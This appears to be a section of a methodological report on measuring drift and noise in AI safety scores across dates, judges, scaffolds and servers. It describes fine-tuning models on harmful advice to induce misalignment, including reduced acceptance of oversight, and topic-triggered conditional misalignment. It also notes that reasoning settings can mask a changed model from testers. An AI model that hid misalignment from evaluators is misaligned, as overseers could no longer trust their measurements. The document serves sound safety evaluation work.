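A scaffold is a program that calls a model several times and combines the results. The main experiment compared direct questions with three scaffolds. In one, called ReAct, the model can use simple tools before answering, and in another, a second copy of the model criticizes the first answer. These two scaffolds each lowered the average safety score by 0.8 points. The third, map-reduce, splits a question into parts, has the model answer each separately and combines the answers. It lowered the score by 7.3 points.

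Map-reduce often removed the answer options when it split a question into parts. Gringras traced 150 questions through this scaffold and found signs of answer options in half of the questions, but in no more than 4% of the parts at any position. When Gringras restored the options for 200 questions on bias and truthfulness, four of five models recovered 40% to 91% of the loss, and Llama 4 recovered none. On sycophancy, map-reduce hardly changed the models' average score, but Opus 4.6 fell by 16.8 points and Llama 4 rose by 18.8.

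In Gringras's variance analysis, the choice of benchmark explained 15.1% of the variation in outcomes and the scaffold 0.5%. The scaffold's small share is consistent with a seven-point drop in the safety rate under one scaffold. The average safety rates were 75.9% for direct questions and 75.1%, 75.0% and 68.6% for the scaffolds. The variance between these four rates is about 0.0009, which is roughly 0.5% of the variance of a single safe-or-unsafe outcome (about 0.19).

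Much of the 15.1% arises because the benchmarks differ in difficulty and in what counts as safe. With direct questions, the models passed 91% of the bias items but only 34% of the sycophancy items. Keeping the same mix of benchmarks prevents these differences from affecting a comparison between dates, but a change of scaffold still affects it. For a single model and benchmark, the scaffold effect can be far larger than the average. DeepSeek V3.2's truthfulness scores differed by as much as 47.5 points between scaffolds.

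### A reliability estimate from five models

Gringras also estimated how reliably a composite score would rank the models if it were averaged over the four benchmarks and the four scaffolds (ways of running the models). The models were the object of measurement, and the benchmarks and scaffolds were random facets. The analysis used five of the six models because one had no valid sycophancy results. The generalizability coefficient was 0.251, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 0.879.

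The variance between the models' universe scores was about 0.00069, a standard deviation of 2.6 points. A coefficient of 0.251 therefore implies a relative error variance of 0.00069 × (1 − 0.251)/0.251 = 0.0021 and a standard error of measurement of 4.5 points. The error is larger than the real differences between models, mainly because models that do well on one benchmark often do badly on another. Gringras projects a coefficient of 0.51 for a composite of 12 benchmarks and eight scaffolds, which would make the error about as large as the real differences.

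The interval is so wide because Gringras calculated it with a bootstrap over only five models, and a typical draw contains just three or four different ones. The estimated differences between models are close to zero when the drawn models happen to be similar, and large when they include the safest and least safe. Collecting many more answers from the same five models would hardly narrow the interval.

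The data are compatible with a coefficient near 0, which would make the ranking worthless, and with one near 0.88, which would make it very good. Gringras correctly concludes that they do not justify basing release decisions on the composite score, but they do not show that the composite is unreliable either. The estimate is also unstable. It rises to 0.58 without the sycophancy benchmark, is 0.37 with a method that can include all six models, and falls to 0 on the data before exclusions. The projection of 0.51 is just as uncertain, because applying the same calculation to the ends of the interval gives 0 and about 0.96.

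This coefficient applies to comparisons between models. When testers track one model over time with the same benchmarks and scaffold, much of the error that makes the ranking uncertain is the same on every date, so it cancels out when they compare dates.

### Telling a new judge or prompt from a changed model

If testers store every answer, they can measure the effect of a new judge directly. In the example at the start of this report, the March judge was perfect, its cheaper replacement made mistakes, and the score fell from 94% to about 91%. To explain the drop, the testers have the June judge label the March answers as well. The difference then splits into two parts:

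total change = (June answers − March answers, both with the June judge) + (June judge − March judge, both on the March answers)

The June judge also scores the March answers at about 91%, so the first part is close to zero and nearly all of the drop comes from the judge. The testers can make this comparison even if the March judge is no longer available, because they still have its old labels.

A judge can also vary between sessions, so the testers should mix the answers from both dates, hide the dates and have the judge label everything in one session. Relabeling a fixed set of stored answers on every occasion gives an early warning of a silent update to the judge. Gringras ran this kind of check after some labels had failed and the judge had to produce them later. The judge repeated its earlier label for 10,683 of 10,870 answers, or 98.3%. If the other 187 labels had all changed in the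 same direction, they would have moved the score by 1.7 points.

Gringras's study also shows how much results can depend on the scoring method. An earlier version used a program that recognized refusals by typical phrases, and the current version uses a language model as the judge. On 11,622 answers, the two methods had a kappa of only 0.35, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The earlier version found that DeepSeek V3.2 had become 14.2 points less cautious on borderline requests, but with the new judge it had become 3.6 points more cautious.

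Scoring programs can misread even multiple-choice answers. One of Gringras's programs mistook the pronoun "I" for an answer letter, which inflated the gap between two scaffolds on a test of facts about AI from 15 points to 48. Gringras found the error by reading the original answers, so testers should store the full text as well as the labels. They should also store the exact prompt and the judge's version and instructions.

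Stored answers do not help when the prompt changes, because the model might have answered the new prompt differently. When testers revise a template, they should run both the old and new versions on the current model. Suppose the old template gave a score of 94% in March, and in June it gives 93% while the new template gives 90%. The score has dropped one point since March with the same template, and the change of template accounts for the other three points, apart from run noise.

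The testers can then start a new series with the June score of 90%. They should not add three points to all later scores to make them comparable with March, because the effect of a template differs between models and the next update may change it. The same overlap works when they switch to another answer format or scaffold. If they replace only some of the items, they can compare the two dates on the unchanged items.

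## Differences between days when the model name stays the same

Testers can hold the items, prompt, judge and settings constant and still get a different score the next day. Run noise explains part of the difference. To find out whether the day also contributes, they can compare answers given on the same day, on consecutive days and several weeks apart. This is the *lag method*; a lag is the time between two answers.

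### How the lag method works

Take two answers to the same item, square the difference between their scores, and average the squares over many such pairs. Half of this average depends on the lag:

- same day: σ²e
- different days: σ²e + σ²o + σ²io
- different days with a lasting change in between: σ²e + σ²o + σ²io + half the average squared change

The same-day figure measures run noise, which may include differences between the provider's servers. The increase from the same-day figure to the one-day figure measures the occasion effect, and further growth at longer lags suggests drift.

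The method works on single answers and on overall scores. The table shows both for the invented 200-item test with one run per item. The last column assumes the drop is the same for every item and does not change the run noise.

| | Same day | Different days | Different days, with a lasting three-point drop in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items whose label differs | 10.0% | 10.8% | 10.9% |
| Half the average squared difference between overall scores | 0.00025 | 0.00037 | 0.00082 |

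Individual labels vary so much between runs that the share that differ from one run to the next hardly changes when the runs are on different days, or even when the overall score drops three points. The overall scores show both effects clearly. But each run of the test gives only one overall score, so testers need to repeat it on many occasions to estimate how much the score shifts between days.

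A difference in scores that grows with the lag between test days is not conclusive evidence of drift. If a fault lasts a week, it usually affects answers from consecutive days alike, but not answers from two weeks apart. The difference then grows with the lag even though nothing has changed permanently. A sudden, lasting change can also look gradual. If a provider replaces a model after day 14 of a 30-day study, the replacement falls between only one of the 29 pairs of consecutive days, but between half of the pairs ten days apart and all of the pairs 25 days apart. The average difference therefore rises with the lag, so testers should also look at the daily scores.

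### Five chatbots, twice a day for a month

The most detailed application of the method concerns political judgments, not safety. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Vasilyev (2026) questioned five chatbot configurations through their ordinary chat websites from September 13 to October 12, 2026. They were Mistral's chatbot, Gemini Flash 3.6, Claude Sonnet 5, and Claude Opus 5 at two effort settings. Each one scored the long-term effect of 40 actions by US presidents, from −5 to +5, and of 15 hypothetical reforms, from 1 to 5. Vasilyev ran both prompts twice in a row each day, always in a fresh temporary chat, which produced 16,500 judgments.

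Vasilyev averaged absolute differences instead of squares. For the presidential actions, the results were:

| Comparison | Average difference in points |
|---|---|
| Same configuration, same day | 0.27–0.39 (Mistral 0.55) |
| Same configuration, one day apart | 0.08–0.20 more than on the same day |
| Same configuration, 25 days apart | a further 0.06–0.14 (Mistral rises from 0.67 to about 1.0) |
| Different configurations, same day | 0.67–0.88 (the two Opus settings 0.38) |

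Except with Mistral, waiting 25 days changed a judgment less than switching to another company's chatbot did. For the reforms, the growth after the first day was smaller or absent.

These figures are not variance components, because absolute differences do not add up the way variances do. The components can be calculated from the raw judgments, which Vasilyev has published. Each prompt listed all 40 actions, so the 40 scores from one run come from a single text, and a random choice early in that text could shift many of them together. The calculation would have to allow for this.

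#### Why the one-day jump is not a clean measure

Vasilyev shuffled the items every day but gave both runs of a day the same order, so the prompts changed only between days. The jump of 0.08 to 0.20 points therefore combines the effects of a new day and a new order, which Vasilyev lists among the study's limitations.

Vasilyev thinks the order is the more likely cause, because one more day of news can hardly change the judgment of an action taken months or years earlier. This argument rules out news but not a change in the service, such as a new hidden instruction. A better argument is that the jump appeared for all five configurations. The three companies are unlikely to have had similar day-to-day disturbances, but the new order affected all of them. The occasion effect may well be close to zero, and the jump is best treated as an upper limit on it.

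Three runs a day, two in a fixed order and one in an order that changed daily, would have separated the occasion effect from the order effect. The difference between the two fixed-order runs on the same day would measure run noise. Any difference beyond that noise would be the occasion effect when comparing fixed-order runs from different days, and the order effect when comparing the two orders on the same day.

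The growth from day 1 to day 25 does not have this flaw, because any two days had different orders. But only five pairs of days are 25 days apart, and each matches one of the first five days of the month with one of the last five. Opus 5 behaved unusually on two of those early days, as described below, so part of its apparent drift comes from an episode that had ended by day 10.

### The same request again the next day

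A study with a cleaner comparison found no jump. In *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, Zhu and Zhang (2026) asked a commercial model to rank ten candidate solutions to an arithmetic task. They sent 100 such requests, then sent byte-identical copies at least 24 hours later. Only 78 of the 100 rankings matched, which they at first called "overnight drift".

They then repeated the requests five times a day on two days, with at least two hours between sessions. Two sessions on the same day gave the same ranking for a median of 80.5% of the requests, and two sessions on different days for 80.0%, so the overnight drift had been noise between runs. A second round over five days in August 2026 gave 81.5% and 81.0%, with a 95% interval for the difference from −1 to +3 percentage points. In a separate test of models from four providers, same-day agreement ranged from 74% to 88%, and agreement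 between days was practically the same as within a day for each of them.

In the second round, agreement within a single day ranged from 78.0% to 82.5%, a spread of 4.5 points, which exceeds Zhu and Zhang's preset limit of three. Some of that spread may be chance, because each daily figure comes from five sessions of 100 requests. The amount of run noise may also differ from day to day. Changes in other traffic could cause this, as Zhu and Zhang showed with a model on their own server. The model used the batch-invariant software described earlier, which should make answers independent of other traffic. Yet two sessions disagreed on 1.3% of well-formed rankings when the server was quiet and on 10.8% when eight other streams of requests were running.

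These results rule out large day-to-day changes in individual answers, at least for this ranking task on the days sampled. They are weaker evidence against a small shift in an average. In the invented test, an occasion effect of one point on the overall score raises the disagreement between labels by only 0.8 points, which is well inside Zhu and Zhang's interval.

Even when testers repeat a request exactly, the full prompt may change from day to day, because chat services often put the current date in the hidden instructions. *The Date You Didn't Set* (2026) varied only this date and recorded whether models refused harmless requests. For two reasoning models, changing it to another plausible date flipped 10% to 14% of the outcomes, while rerunning the same date with the requests in a different batch order flipped 8% to 9%. Half the difference between these two rates gives a rough estimate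 of the item×occasion variance, between 0.005 and 0.03. Averaged over 200 items, even the larger value would move a score by only about 1.2 points. Consistent with this, no plausible date significantly changed any model's overall refusal rate.

Implausible dates had larger effects. With dates such as 1941 or 1963, one small model refused 24% to 31% of the harmless requests, up from 9%. Testers who write their own system prompt can keep the date fixed, which removes this source of variation.

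### Three changes behind unchanged names

Small average differences between days can hide rare large ones. Vasilyev's daily averages revealed three changes in the services, none of which came with a new model name.

| Chatbot | When | What changed | Other signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | six days between September 18 and 24 | average comment length from 71.0 to 82.5 characters; average reform score from 3.67 to 3.41 | reported a later knowledge cutoff |
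| Mistral | September 27 to the end of the study | average confidence in its action scores from 4.05 to 2.92; comments on actions from 30.8 to 89.5 characters | renamed and removed menu options |
| Claude Opus 5, high effort | five days between September 15 and 21 | actions scored zero from 0.3% to 8.0% | none |

By the definitions used so far, the Sonnet and Opus episodes are occasion variance, because the behavior returned to normal. The Mistral change is drift, at least as far as the study could follow it. It coincided with Vasilyev's account moving to a new version of the product, and Mistral does not say which model that version uses.

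#### Testing the changes by shuffling days

Vasilyev tested the changes with *permutation tests*, which ask how often chance alone would produce a difference as large as the observed one. Every day, Vasilyev had asked Sonnet for its knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training data end. It normally answered January 2026, but on six days it answered August 2026. On one further day it gave both answers, and Vasilyev left that day out. The test then went as follows:

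1. Average each quantity, such as comment length, over all the answers of each day.
2. Calculate the difference between the average of the six August days and that of the 23 January days.
3. Choose any six of the 29 days, call them August days, and calculate the difference again. There are 475,020 ways to do this.
4. Count the share of these choices that give a difference at least as large as the real one. That share is the p-value.

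The p-value was below 0.0001 for comment length and 0.0004 for the reform scores. Using one average per day was right because it avoids treating a chatbot's 110 daily judgments as independent.

The test assumes that, without a change in the service, every set of six days would be equally likely to have the longest comments. If comment length drifted slowly over the month, neighboring days would be similar, and a cluster of days with long comments would be less surprising than the p-value suggests. A stricter test would keep the spacing between the six days fixed and slide the whole pattern along the calendar. The pattern spans seven days, so it has only 24 possible positions in a 30-day month, and the p-value could not fall below 1/24, or about 0.04.

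The best evidence about Sonnet therefore comes from September 22, in the middle of the episode. That day it again gave January as its cutoff, and its comments and its ratings of how contested the reforms were returned to their usual levels. The next day all of them went back to the episode's unusual values. Gradual drift would not produce that pattern, but switching between two models or configurations would. A model's statement about its own cutoff is unreliable, but here it was a useful way to identify the unusual days without looking at the scores.

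Opus 5 had no such marker, and Vasilyev found the five unusual days by looking at the scores. Testing those days against the rest would have been circular, because the five most unusual days in any month will look different from the others. Vasilyev instead compared all nine days before September 22, when Anthropic released Opus 5.5, with all the days from that date on. The first group included four ordinary days, which reduced the difference, but 11 of the 12 quantities still differed significantly at the 5% level.

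The 12 quantities come from two effort settings of one model, whose daily average scores (ignoring the sign) had a correlation of 0.93, so they are not 12 separate pieces of evidence. The two settings ran in separate chats and would not share run noise, so the correlation also means that whatever happened must have affected something they had in common. Vasilyev does not know what it was, and the only version of the system prompt that Anthropic has published for Opus 5 dates from July.

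The Mistral change hardly needs a statistical test, because for five of the eight quantities Vasilyev examined, the ranges of daily values before and after the switch did not overlap. The switch also reduced run noise. The average difference between two same-day runs fell from 0.66 to 0.46 points, so a standard error estimated from the first half of the month would have been too large for the second half.

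#### Occasion variance that comes in episodes

The Opus episode shows that comparing only two test dates can mislead. Ignoring the sign, Opus's average action score at high effort was about 2.0 on the unusual days and 2.8 on the others. A tester who compared September 16 with October 1 would have seen a large rise and might have reported a lasting change, while one who compared September 14 with October 1 would have seen almost no difference.

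It also shows that a single standard deviation can describe occasion variance badly. A shift of 0.8 points on five days out of 30 gives a standard deviation of about 0.3, but no typical day was 0.3 points from the average. Most days were normal, and a few were far off. Testers who measured day-to-day variation during a quiet week in October would have concluded that it was very small, and the next episode would have looked like drift.

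Vasilyev's evidence comes from consumer websites, where a company may change the model, the hidden instructions and the tools at any time. A pinned model accessed through an API should have fewer such changes. But the Anthropic incident reports described in the first section show that faults can affect a service for weeks while its model names stay the same.

### A daily rhythm in GPT-4o

If the servers' workload affected the quality of answers, scores would rise and fall with the time of day. Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Evidence for Daily and Weekly Periodic Variability in GPT-4o Performance*, looked for this pattern in a dated snapshot of GPT-4o. They asked it the same multiple-choice physics question ten times every three hours from August 5 to October 31, 2025, always with the same prompt and a temperature of 1. The question had four options, and the model earned a quarter of a point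 for each option it judged correctly. They collected 6,930 answers at 693 points in time, with a gap of only one day due to technical problems, and the average score was 0.632.

The study found no significant trend (p = 0.303). The fitted line fell by about 1.4 points on a 100-point scale over the three months, but the 95% interval ran from a drop of roughly four points to a rise of one, so the study could have missed a decline of a few points.

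To look for rhythms, Tschisgale and Wulff averaged the ten answers at each point in time and applied a Fourier analysis, which splits a series into waves of different frequencies and measures how much each wave contributes to the variance. Six frequencies exceeded the significance threshold, with periods of 7.3 days, 5.5 days, 30.9 hours, 21.0 hours, 9.6 hours and 8.6 hours. They attribute 20.3% of the variance in the averages to these rhythms.

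None of the six has a period of 24 hours. The paper attributes this to the daily rhythm changing shape over the week, which would move its power to neighboring frequencies. Scores were highest at 9 a.m. German time on Wednesdays, when most of North America is asleep, and the paper suggests that the servers may have had more spare capacity then. It calls this reasoning speculative.

#### What the published numbers imply

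Run noise can explain nearly all of the variation between the averages. The standard deviation of a single answer was 0.260. If nothing differed between points in time except chance, the average of ten answers would have a standard deviation of

0.260 / √10 = 0.082

The first version of the paper reports 0.0829 for the averages, or about 0.083. The second version no longer prints this figure, but it keeps the 0.260 and the 20.3%. Subtracting the variances leaves

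√(0.0829² − 0.0822²) ≈ 0.011

or an occasion standard deviation of about one point on a 100-point scale. This estimate cannot be told from zero. With 693 averages, the standard error of the leftover variance is more than three times the leftover itself. The data are compatible with no occasion variance at all and with a standard deviation of up to about three points.

On these figures, run noise makes up about 98% of the variance in the averages, leaving about 2% for daily rhythms, weekly rhythms and everything else. Even at the upper end of the uncertainty range, the remainder is about 13%, less than the 20.3% reported as periodic in the paper.

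Pure noise could yield such a figure, given how the paper tested for rhythms. Tschisgale and Wulff cut the series into overlapping segments of 175 points, which gives about 88 frequencies. They compared each frequency with its own 5% threshold, obtained by shuffling the series 1,000 times. A series without any rhythm would exceed between four and five of the 88 thresholds on average. Over a quarter of such series would exceed six or more, so the six observed peaks are unremarkable.

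The percentage is the total power at the six peaks divided by the variance. But frequencies that exceed a threshold by chance have high power because they were selected for it. With the paper's settings, pure noise with the same total variance would give a frequency that passed the threshold a power of about 0.00024, and the six published values average 0.00023. Six chance peaks would therefore account for about 21% of the variance by the paper's formula.

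The explanation for the missing 24-hour peak is also too flexible for the observed peaks to test it strongly. A daily rhythm that varies over the week can produce power at any multiple of one cycle per week. The analysis could distinguish frequencies about a third of a cycle per week apart, so any peak would have been within one and a half of those steps of a predicted frequency.

Chance could also explain the difference between the best and worst times of the week. The average for each of the 56 combinations of weekday and hour is based on about 125 answers and has a standard error of 2.3 points. The highest and lowest of 56 such averages would typically be about 11 points apart by chance. The color scale on the paper's chart of these averages has marks from 0.58 to 0.68, a similar range of 10 points.

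GPT-4o could still have had a daily rhythm too small to distinguish from the remaining variance. Tschisgale and Wulff have published their data, so other researchers could test for one with a threshold that allows for 88 comparisons. The study is more useful as a limit on occasion variance. Because it used a single item, its estimate combines the occasion effect with the item×occasion effect. Together, these have a standard deviation of 6.4 points in the invented test, which this design would easily have detected. For this physics question, the true figure was probably below three points. The same may not hold for borderline harmful requests, because content filters and hidden instructions probably affect those more than they affect physics questions.

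Tschisgale and Wulff recommend measuring every hour for at least a week, with ten answers each time, which comes to at least 1,680 answers per item. The rhythms they report do not justify that schedule. The episodes Vasilyev reports are a reason to spread runs over several days, but the Opus episode lasted a week, so even a full week of testing could have fallen entirely inside it.

### ChatGPT-5 two months apart

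The largest reported difference between two dates under one model name is the reversal in ChatGPT-5's safety behavior between August and October 2025, described in the first section. Kirgis and colleagues found it by comparing their own results with SpiralBench's.

These results provide only one lag for the lag method, of about seven weeks. Neither team repeated its test on the same day or within the same week, so the data can't be used to estimate run noise between sessions or occasion variance. A reversal this large across 14 conversations is not chance, and GPT-4o's steady score makes a difference in procedure an unlikely explanation. But a temporary state that affected only ChatGPT-5 would not appear in GPT-4o's score, just as the other chatbots' results in Vasilyev's study did not show what happened to Opus. The design can therefore establish that ChatGPT-5 behaved differently on the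 two dates, but not whether the difference lasted.

Circumstantial evidence outside the scores makes a lasting change more likely. Both teams used the name gpt-5-chat-latest, which points to whichever version ChatGPT currently uses, according to OpenAI documentation quoted by Kirgis and colleagues. Kaplan also notes that the provider can redirect such a name to an updated model while the name stays the same. A replaced model would explain the result without any fault in the service. Kirgis and colleagues also describe the public pressure OpenAI faced over this kind of behavior at the time.

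Kirgis and colleagues draw the stronger conclusion that "the very next day" the model people use can differ dramatically from the one researchers tested, but none of their tests were one day apart. Zhu and Zhang compared consecutive days and found no difference beyond run noise, and in Vasilyev's study most consecutive days were alike. The Mistral migration shows that a model can change overnight, but we can't tell from two tests seven weeks apart how often that happens.

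If a second session a few days after each test had given the same results as the first, a fault lasting a day or two could not have explained the reversal. Repeating the 14 conversations with both models in August and again in October would have taken 56 more conversations, all automated. An episode as long as the one in Opus 5 could still have covered both sessions of a pair, so the second session should come at least a week or two after the first. Nobody can add the August session now, because the provider controls which model runs under the name.

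## Calibrating a drift test with unchanged and deliberately changed models

Neither team that tested ChatGPT-5 in 2025 measured how far its score would have moved if the model had stayed the same. Testers need that figure to interpret a difference between dates, and they need to know how large a real change must be before their test detects it. Kaplan measured both in the October 2026 drift study, first comparing each model with itself, then training copies of it on known amounts of harmful advice and recording how far their scores moved. The method comes from Kaplan's *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (2026), which tested whether techniques that make a model cheaper to run also worsen its answers.

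### Stems, paraphrases and paired answers

Kaplan tested two small open models. Qwen3.5-9B can write out its reasoning before answering, and users can switch this mode off. Llama 3.1 8B always answers directly. The self-interest questions test whether the model turns down resources, access or influence that its task does not require. The oversight questions test whether it accepts being stopped or modified by its operator. Each of these two sets has 30 *stems*, or basic questions. Another language model wrote six paraphrases of each stem, for 180 prompts per set. A further set has 35 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard safety benchmark, without paraphrases. A language-model classifier labels each answer, and the score is the share labeled aligned. Hedged answers count as not aligned.

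Kaplan treats the question stem as the statistical unit because the six paraphrases of a question form a cluster. It computes confidence intervals by bootstrapping over stems, keeping each stem's paraphrases together, and pairs every comparison by prompt.

The paraphrases multiplied the variance of a comparison by a factor that ranged from about 1, for a copy whose behavior hardly changed, to 3, for the copy that changed most. The difference probably arose because harmful training affected some stems much more than others. At a factor of 3, 180 answers give only as much precision as 60 unrelated ones. An error bar calculated from an unchanged model can therefore be too narrow for a model that has changed.

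### Readings when nothing has changed

Kaplan calls a model together with its training and settings an *arm*. For the null test, every arm answered every prompt twice. Across 40 arms, the two self-interest scores typically differed by about 3 points, and the signed differences averaged 0.6 points. If 3 points is the standard deviation, that average has a standard error of about 0.5, so it is compatible with zero.

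The 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in 2 of the 40 arms, as expected by chance. Forty tests are only a rough check, because a method with a 10% false alarm rate would also produce two or fewer false alarms about one time in five. The interval excluded zero in one arm for oversight and in none for harmful requests. Together, that makes three false alarms in 120 tests, so a true rate above about 7% is unlikely.

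Both samples pass through the same software, so this test cannot expose a fault that affects them equally. Kaplan's earlier study checked for such faults with another null test. It used speculative decoding, in which a small model proposes words and the large model accepts or rejects them by a rule that, in theory, leaves the output probabilities unchanged. Any measured difference had to come from the implementation, and the test exposed two defects. The drift study has no such test. Kaplan ran the retrained copies by adding small sets of weights to the original model, so he could have tested the software by adding a set of zeros, which would leave the model unchanged.

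#### Where the noise comes from

Kaplan divides the variability of a paired comparison into three parts. Labeling the same answers again gives the classifier's share. Subtracting that share from the variability in the null test gives the share from the model's own randomness. The remainder reflects real differences between the two arms that vary from question to question.

The classifier accounted for 2% to 16% of the variability on self-interest, with the highest share for Qwen with reasoning on, whose answers varied least. The models' randomness accounted for 73% to 96%, leaving a remainder of up to 25%. More questions would therefore improve precision much more than a better classifier would.

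These shares apply only if the classifier stays the same. Messing found far larger effects when different judges labeled the same answers. Judges also differed in Kaplan's earlier study of answer quality, where Claude Opus 5 rated answers 0.36 points lower on a seven-point scale than Claude Sonnet 5 did. Kaplan had chosen 0.3 points in advance as the smallest difference that would matter in practice, so replacing Sonnet with Opus between two dates would have looked like a real loss of quality.

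#### The smallest detectable drift

The table shows the smallest drift, in percentage points, that the test would detect 80% of the time (2.8 standard errors). Each range covers two comparisons in which Kaplan found little or no drift.

| Model | Self-interest | Oversight | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on | 2.5–3.2 | 5.2–5.7 | 11.1–14.7 |
| Qwen, reasoning off | 6.5–8.0 | 8.6–8.7 | 21.7–23.3 |
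| Llama | 8.3–10.8 | 7.6–11.3 | 19.6–20.5 |

On self-interest, Qwen gives the aligned answer about 95% of the time with reasoning on and 85% with reasoning off, compared with about 63% for Llama. Run noise grows as the score moves away from 100%, which explains most of the differences between rows. Detecting a five-point drift in the noisier cases would take 50 to 140 stems. The harmful requests are the most similar to an ordinary safety benchmark, but there are only 35 of them, so the test would usually miss a 10-point rise in compliance.

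### Training in a known amount of drift

To create drift of known strength, Kaplan fine-tuned copies of each model on the same 6,000 medical questions, with the same amount of training. The copies differed only in *dose*, the share of training answers that were subtly harmful instead of correct.

Kaplan compared each copy with the one trained on correct advice only, because harmless training also changes behavior. Training on correct medical advice alone lowered refusal of harmful requests by 19 points in Llama and 31 points in Qwen with reasoning off. In a comparison with the original model, this drop would also have counted as an effect of the harmful answers.

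| Harmful share of the training answers | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interest drift in points, Qwen, reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Self-interest drift in points, Qwen, reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
| Self-interest drift in points, Llama | not tested | not tested | −18.6 | −26.5 | −30.6 |
| Harmful answers to new medical questions, Qwen, reasoning on | 0% | 0% | 2% | 4% | 7% |
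| Harmful answers to new medical questions, Qwen, reasoning off | 8% | 25% | 42% | 51% | 54% |

With reasoning on, Qwen seemed to resist harmful training until harmful examples made up 90% of the training data. With reasoning off, the same trained copies were less aligned at each higher share of harmful data. Measurements of their internal activations agreed with the second result. At 75% harmful data, the power-seeking measurement had moved 71% as far as it did at 100%.

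Part of the contrast between reasoning on and off comes from the percentage scale. At 75% harmful data with reasoning off, the score fell from 87.8% to 57.4%, a drop of 1.7 in log-odds. With reasoning on, the reference copy scored 96.6%, and the same drop in log-odds would have brought it to about 84%. The measured score was 95.4%, so reasoning suppressed most of the drift at this dose. It suppressed less at 100% harmful data, where the drop with reasoning on was less than a third as large as with reasoning off in percentage points, but three quarters as large in log-odds.

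These results also show that a test able to detect a small drift can still miss a deliberate change to the model. With reasoning on, the test could detect a drift of 3 points but missed the effect of training on 75% harmful data. The same training produced a drift of more than six standard errors with reasoning off, even though the test was less than half as precise.

A few sentences of reasoning hid most of the change. In another experiment at the 75% dose, the drift was 20.9 points without reasoning and 4.7 points after 256 tokens of reasoning. Kaplan found little sign that the model planned misaligned behavior and then concealed it, since misaligned reasoning led to an aligned answer in fewer than 2% of replies. A more likely explanation is that the training examples, which contained no reasoning, mainly changed how the model answers without reasoning first.

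#### How much drift a null result could hide

When Kaplan detects no drift, the study reports an *equivalence bound*, the smallest range around zero that contains the whole 90% confidence interval. For the 75% dose with reasoning on, the interval runs from −2.9 to +0.9 points, so the bound is 2.9 points. A second copy, trained on the same data with a different random seed, has a bound of 4.3 points.

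For the 25% dose with reasoning off, the measured drift of 4.7 points is not significantly different from zero, but the bound is 9.2 points, so the true drift could be almost twice as large as measured. Readers can compare this bound with a margin of their own, whereas an ordinary equivalence test starts from a given margin. Kaplan uses five points as a reference but did not set it before the measurements.

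### Keeping the reasoning setting fixed

A change in the reasoning setting can look like drift even if nobody has retrained the model. The original Qwen gave the aligned self-interest answer 95.6% of the time with reasoning on and 82.8% with it off. Testers who used reasoning in March but not in June would see a drop of about 13 points.

The opposite switch could hide a real change. Suppose testers measure the original Qwen in March with reasoning off and get 82.8%. By June, somebody has fine-tuned it on 75% harmful advice, and the testers leave reasoning on. The model would score about 95% and seem to have become safer.

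Testers cannot correct for the reasoning setting afterwards, because its effect differs between models and tests. *When Thinking Backfires* (2025) reports that four Qwen3 models gave misaligned answers more often with reasoning on, the opposite of Kaplan's result. The largest gap was on HarmBench, where Qwen3-32B gave misaligned answers 30.2% of the time with reasoning on and 4.5% with it off. In *SafeRBench* (2025), reasoning made the smallest and largest Qwen3 models riskier but the medium-sized ones safer.

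The limit on reasoning length and the treatment of unfinished answers also have to stay the same. In Kaplan's main experiments, the copy trained on correct advice ran out of tokens at least once on 30% of the prompts. Kaplan discarded these attempts and asked again. When Kaplan instead cut the reasoning off at 4,096 tokens and made the model answer, the drift at 75% harmful data was 4.4 points, not 1.2, and it was detectable. Some of the apparent resistance may therefore come from discarding these attempts.

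Kaplan recommends testing with reasoning both on and off. For repeated tests, this means keeping a separate series for each setting and comparing new scores only with earlier scores in the same series.

### One model on different servers

Kaplan ran the models on rented servers, starting new ones during the study. The original Qwen's scores varied by up to about 3 points between server instances. With reasoning on, most doses ran on different instances from the reference copy, so Kaplan warns against treating differences of that size as drift.

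The servers may not have caused these differences. In the one comparison Kaplan reports in detail, a later instance scored 2.8 points lower than the first, with a 95% interval from −5.6 to −0.3. The difference shrank to 0.3 points when Kaplan excluded replies that took no position. The first experiment also used a different type of GPU from the later ones, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of starting a new server.

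More controlled comparisons suggest that software matters more than hardware. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran identical model weights on different inference engines, the programs that execute a model, at temperature zero and one request at a time. For one small reasoning model, the jailbreak success rate varied by 8.9 points between engines, while Llama 3.1 8B was consistently robust. The reasoning model's accuracy on a set of mathematics problems varied by up to 16.6 points between engines. Changing the type of graphics processor but not the engine changed the mathematics scores by about one point at most.

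Some of the gaps between engines came from hidden default settings, which testers can correct, and others from optimizations that alter the arithmetic. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that replacing only the routine that calculates attention in one engine changed the text of 39% to 55% of the answers. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) finds that rates of invented facts varied about as much between two servers with the same hardware as between different types of hardware, and attributes the variation to run noise.

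Kaplan kept the engine and its version fixed, so the large effects that Pape and colleagues found should not occur in the drift study. But even a modest server effect would reduce the study's precision. If scores on different instances had a standard deviation of 1.5 points beyond run noise, the smallest detectable drift between two instances would rise from 3.2 points to 6.7. Resampling the stems would not reveal an effect that shifts them all equally. Users of a commercial service face a larger risk, because the provider can replace the engine without telling them.

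### How far the calibration carries over

The figures apply to two models with 8 to 9 billion parameters, and testers cannot transfer the dose to other models or topics. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes a similar experiment with GPT-4o. Misalignment appeared when 25% of the training data was incorrect health advice, but insecure code had to make up 75%. Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, also trained GPT-4o on mixtures and saw noticeable effects on moral alignment only when more than 75% of the data was incorrect. Their evidence is harder to use because the abstract and the results section contradict each other on whether smaller amounts of incorrect data harm the model's performance.

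Fine-tuning on bad advice is also a poor imitation of most updates. A provider may change training data, filters and hidden instructions together, and the effect may appear only on particular topics. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), a model trained on a mix of ordinary recipes and poisonous fish recipes looked aligned on standard questions but misbehaved when the conversation turned to fish or the sea. Kaplan's doses show that the test detects a broad shift in self-interest, but it might miss a narrow one.

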